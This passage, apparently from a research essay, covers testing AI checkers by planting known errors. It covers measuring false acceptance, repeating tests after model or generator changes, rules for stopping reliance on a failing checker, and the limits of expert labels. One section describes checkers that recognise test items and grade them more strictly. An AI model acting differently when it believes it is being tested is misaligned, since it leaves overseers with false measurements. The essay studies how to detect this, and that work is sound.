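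In the illustration, reviewers with a false alarm rate of 5 percent catch 50 percent of errors alone and 91.1 percent with the checker, which gives scores of 1.65 and 2.99. In this model, the squared scores of independent sources of evidence add, so the checker contributes 2.99² − 1.65², or about 6.25. The organization can compare this with the square of the checker's score when it works alone on the same cases. If the checker's own squared score is higher, either its evidence overlaps with what reviewers already notice or they are not using it fully, perhaps because they defer to it even when it is wrong.

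Repeating the test on new cases can also reveal that a checker has stopped working, for example because the work it checks has changed. The tests can't be very small. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from those who catch 90 percent, but would not reveal a gradual decline from one test to the next.

### Whether models recognise the test

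A checker may be stricter with items that it recognises as tests, which would make its measured error rate too low. Houston's analysts reported recognising about 6 percent of their test cases. A developer can measure a model's recognition directly by mixing planted and real items and asking the model, in a separate call, which are planted.

Testing whether an AI checker can tell planted items from real ones requires showing it both kinds. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs written by AI for students' work. That count alone doesn't show that the imitations were convincing, because an annotator who always answered "student" would have been wrong about all 196. The informative figure is the share of planted items that the checker calls planted, minus the share of real items that it calls planted.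 If the difference is close to zero, the checker can't tell them apart.

A model that can identify tests when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise, or may not change its verdicts. To measure the effect on verdicts, a developer could add an obvious sign of a test, such as a telling file name, to a random half of the planted errors. If the checker accepts fewer of the marked errors, recognizing a test affects its verdicts. With 500 errors in each half, the developer would have roughly an even chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 5 and 8 percent. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the unmarked errors may already look like tests.

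The best precaution is probably to plant errors by slightly editing live outputs and sending them through the normal system. Developers should also keep test items private and replace them regularly, because a model may have seen published ones in training.

### When to measure again and when to stop

The test is worth repeating whenever the checker changes. In the audit by Rosset and colleagues, upgrading WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 sharply reduced its false acceptance rate but nearly doubled its false alarm rate. Overall accuracy rose only from 67 to 70 percent, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed both changes. Specialised training doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the hospital study, a medically trained judge did worse than a general model of the same size, and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Changes to written rules also need testing, since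 new rules made Yao and colleagues' checkers worse on two kinds of data.

A new generator is just as important a reason to measure the checker's error rates again, because better generators can produce wrong answers that are harder to reject. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula still holds when the proportion of right answers changes, as long as the checker's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler found that those rates may change with the generator. On biology questions, one checker's τ − *f* was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's.

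Old error rates can reverse a comparison between generators. Suppose a developer measures the checker on generator A and finds that it accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A is right 60 percent of the time, so the checker accepts 66 percent of its answers, and the correction returns 60 percent. Generator B is right only 50 percent of the time. The checker still accepts 90 percent of B's right answers, but B's mistakes are more convincing and the checker accepts half of them. It accepts 70 percent of B's answers overall, and the correction with A's error rates gives 67 percent, so B looks better than A although it is worse. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

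The task can also change without notice. A developer can detect this by planting errors regularly, if it decides beforehand what result is bad enough to act on. For example, it might plant 100 errors a week for a checker that normally accepts 1 percent of them, and stop relying on the checker if it accepts four or more in a week. This rule would cause an unnecessary stop about once a year. If the false acceptance rate rose to 5 percent, the rule would have a 74 percent chance of catching the change in the first week and a 93 percent chance within two weeks.

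Someone outside the team whose deadlines depend on the checker should have the authority to apply such a rule. Houston has a separate quality division run its covert tests for a similar reason. The checker should return to use only after it passes a new test.

An organization that stops using a checker also needs a substitute. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organization with an excellent checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but its reviewers' skills decline, and it catches only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, reviewers stay in practice and catch 75.0 percent when it fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but there is some evidence of the same problem in medicine. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, the detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4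 percent, although the study couldn't establish that lost skill was the cause. An organization without practised reviewers could use a different checker, delay the decisions or suspend the service.

### Cost, uncertain truth and unknown errors

The main objection to this kind of testing is the expert time it takes. If an expert needs ten minutes to confirm each item, a test with 3,000 wrong outputs takes 500 hours. That is reasonable for a checker that controls drug orders, but not for one that filters restaurant recommendations. A developer who can tolerate a false acceptance rate of 1 percent needs only a tenth as many items. Creating wrong outputs by mechanically editing ones already known to be right takes even less time.

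Spending more on labeling can't always establish whether an output is correct. Rosset and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other only moderately about whether a web task had succeeded. Such disagreement limits how low a measured error rate can go. Suppose experts label 3,000 outputs as incorrect, but 30 of them are actually correct. A perfect checker will accept those 30 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 1 percent. Experts can re-examine the apparent false acceptances, but they should also re-examine some of the rejections. Otherwise they will correct only the label errors that count against the checker. For tasks where experts can't agree on the right verdict, a claim of 1 error in 1,000 has no clear meaning.

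The most serious objection is that known errors may not resemble unknown ones. Gan and Gan acknowledge that planted errors only measure how well the kinds someone thought to plant are detected. In the study of Java programs, 68 percent of the AI-written errors were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, while 28 percent of real student errors fitted none of the named categories. If a checker accepts 1 percent of one kind of error and 60 percent of another, its overall rate is 7 percent when the second kind makes up a tenth of all errors and 31 percent when it makes up half. Developers should therefore publish a rate for each kind and keep some kinds secret from the checker's builders.

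Evaluators can also test whether the planted errors are realistic by comparing how often the checker accepts planted errors and real ones. A random sample of outputs taken before the checker sees them is a fairer source of real errors than user complaints, which include only errors the checker missed. If experts label 5,000 such outputs and 1 percent are wrong, they will find about 50 real errors. A checker that accepts 3 percent of planted errors should accept one or two of these. If it accepts ten, the planted errors are too easy to catch and the published error rate is too low.
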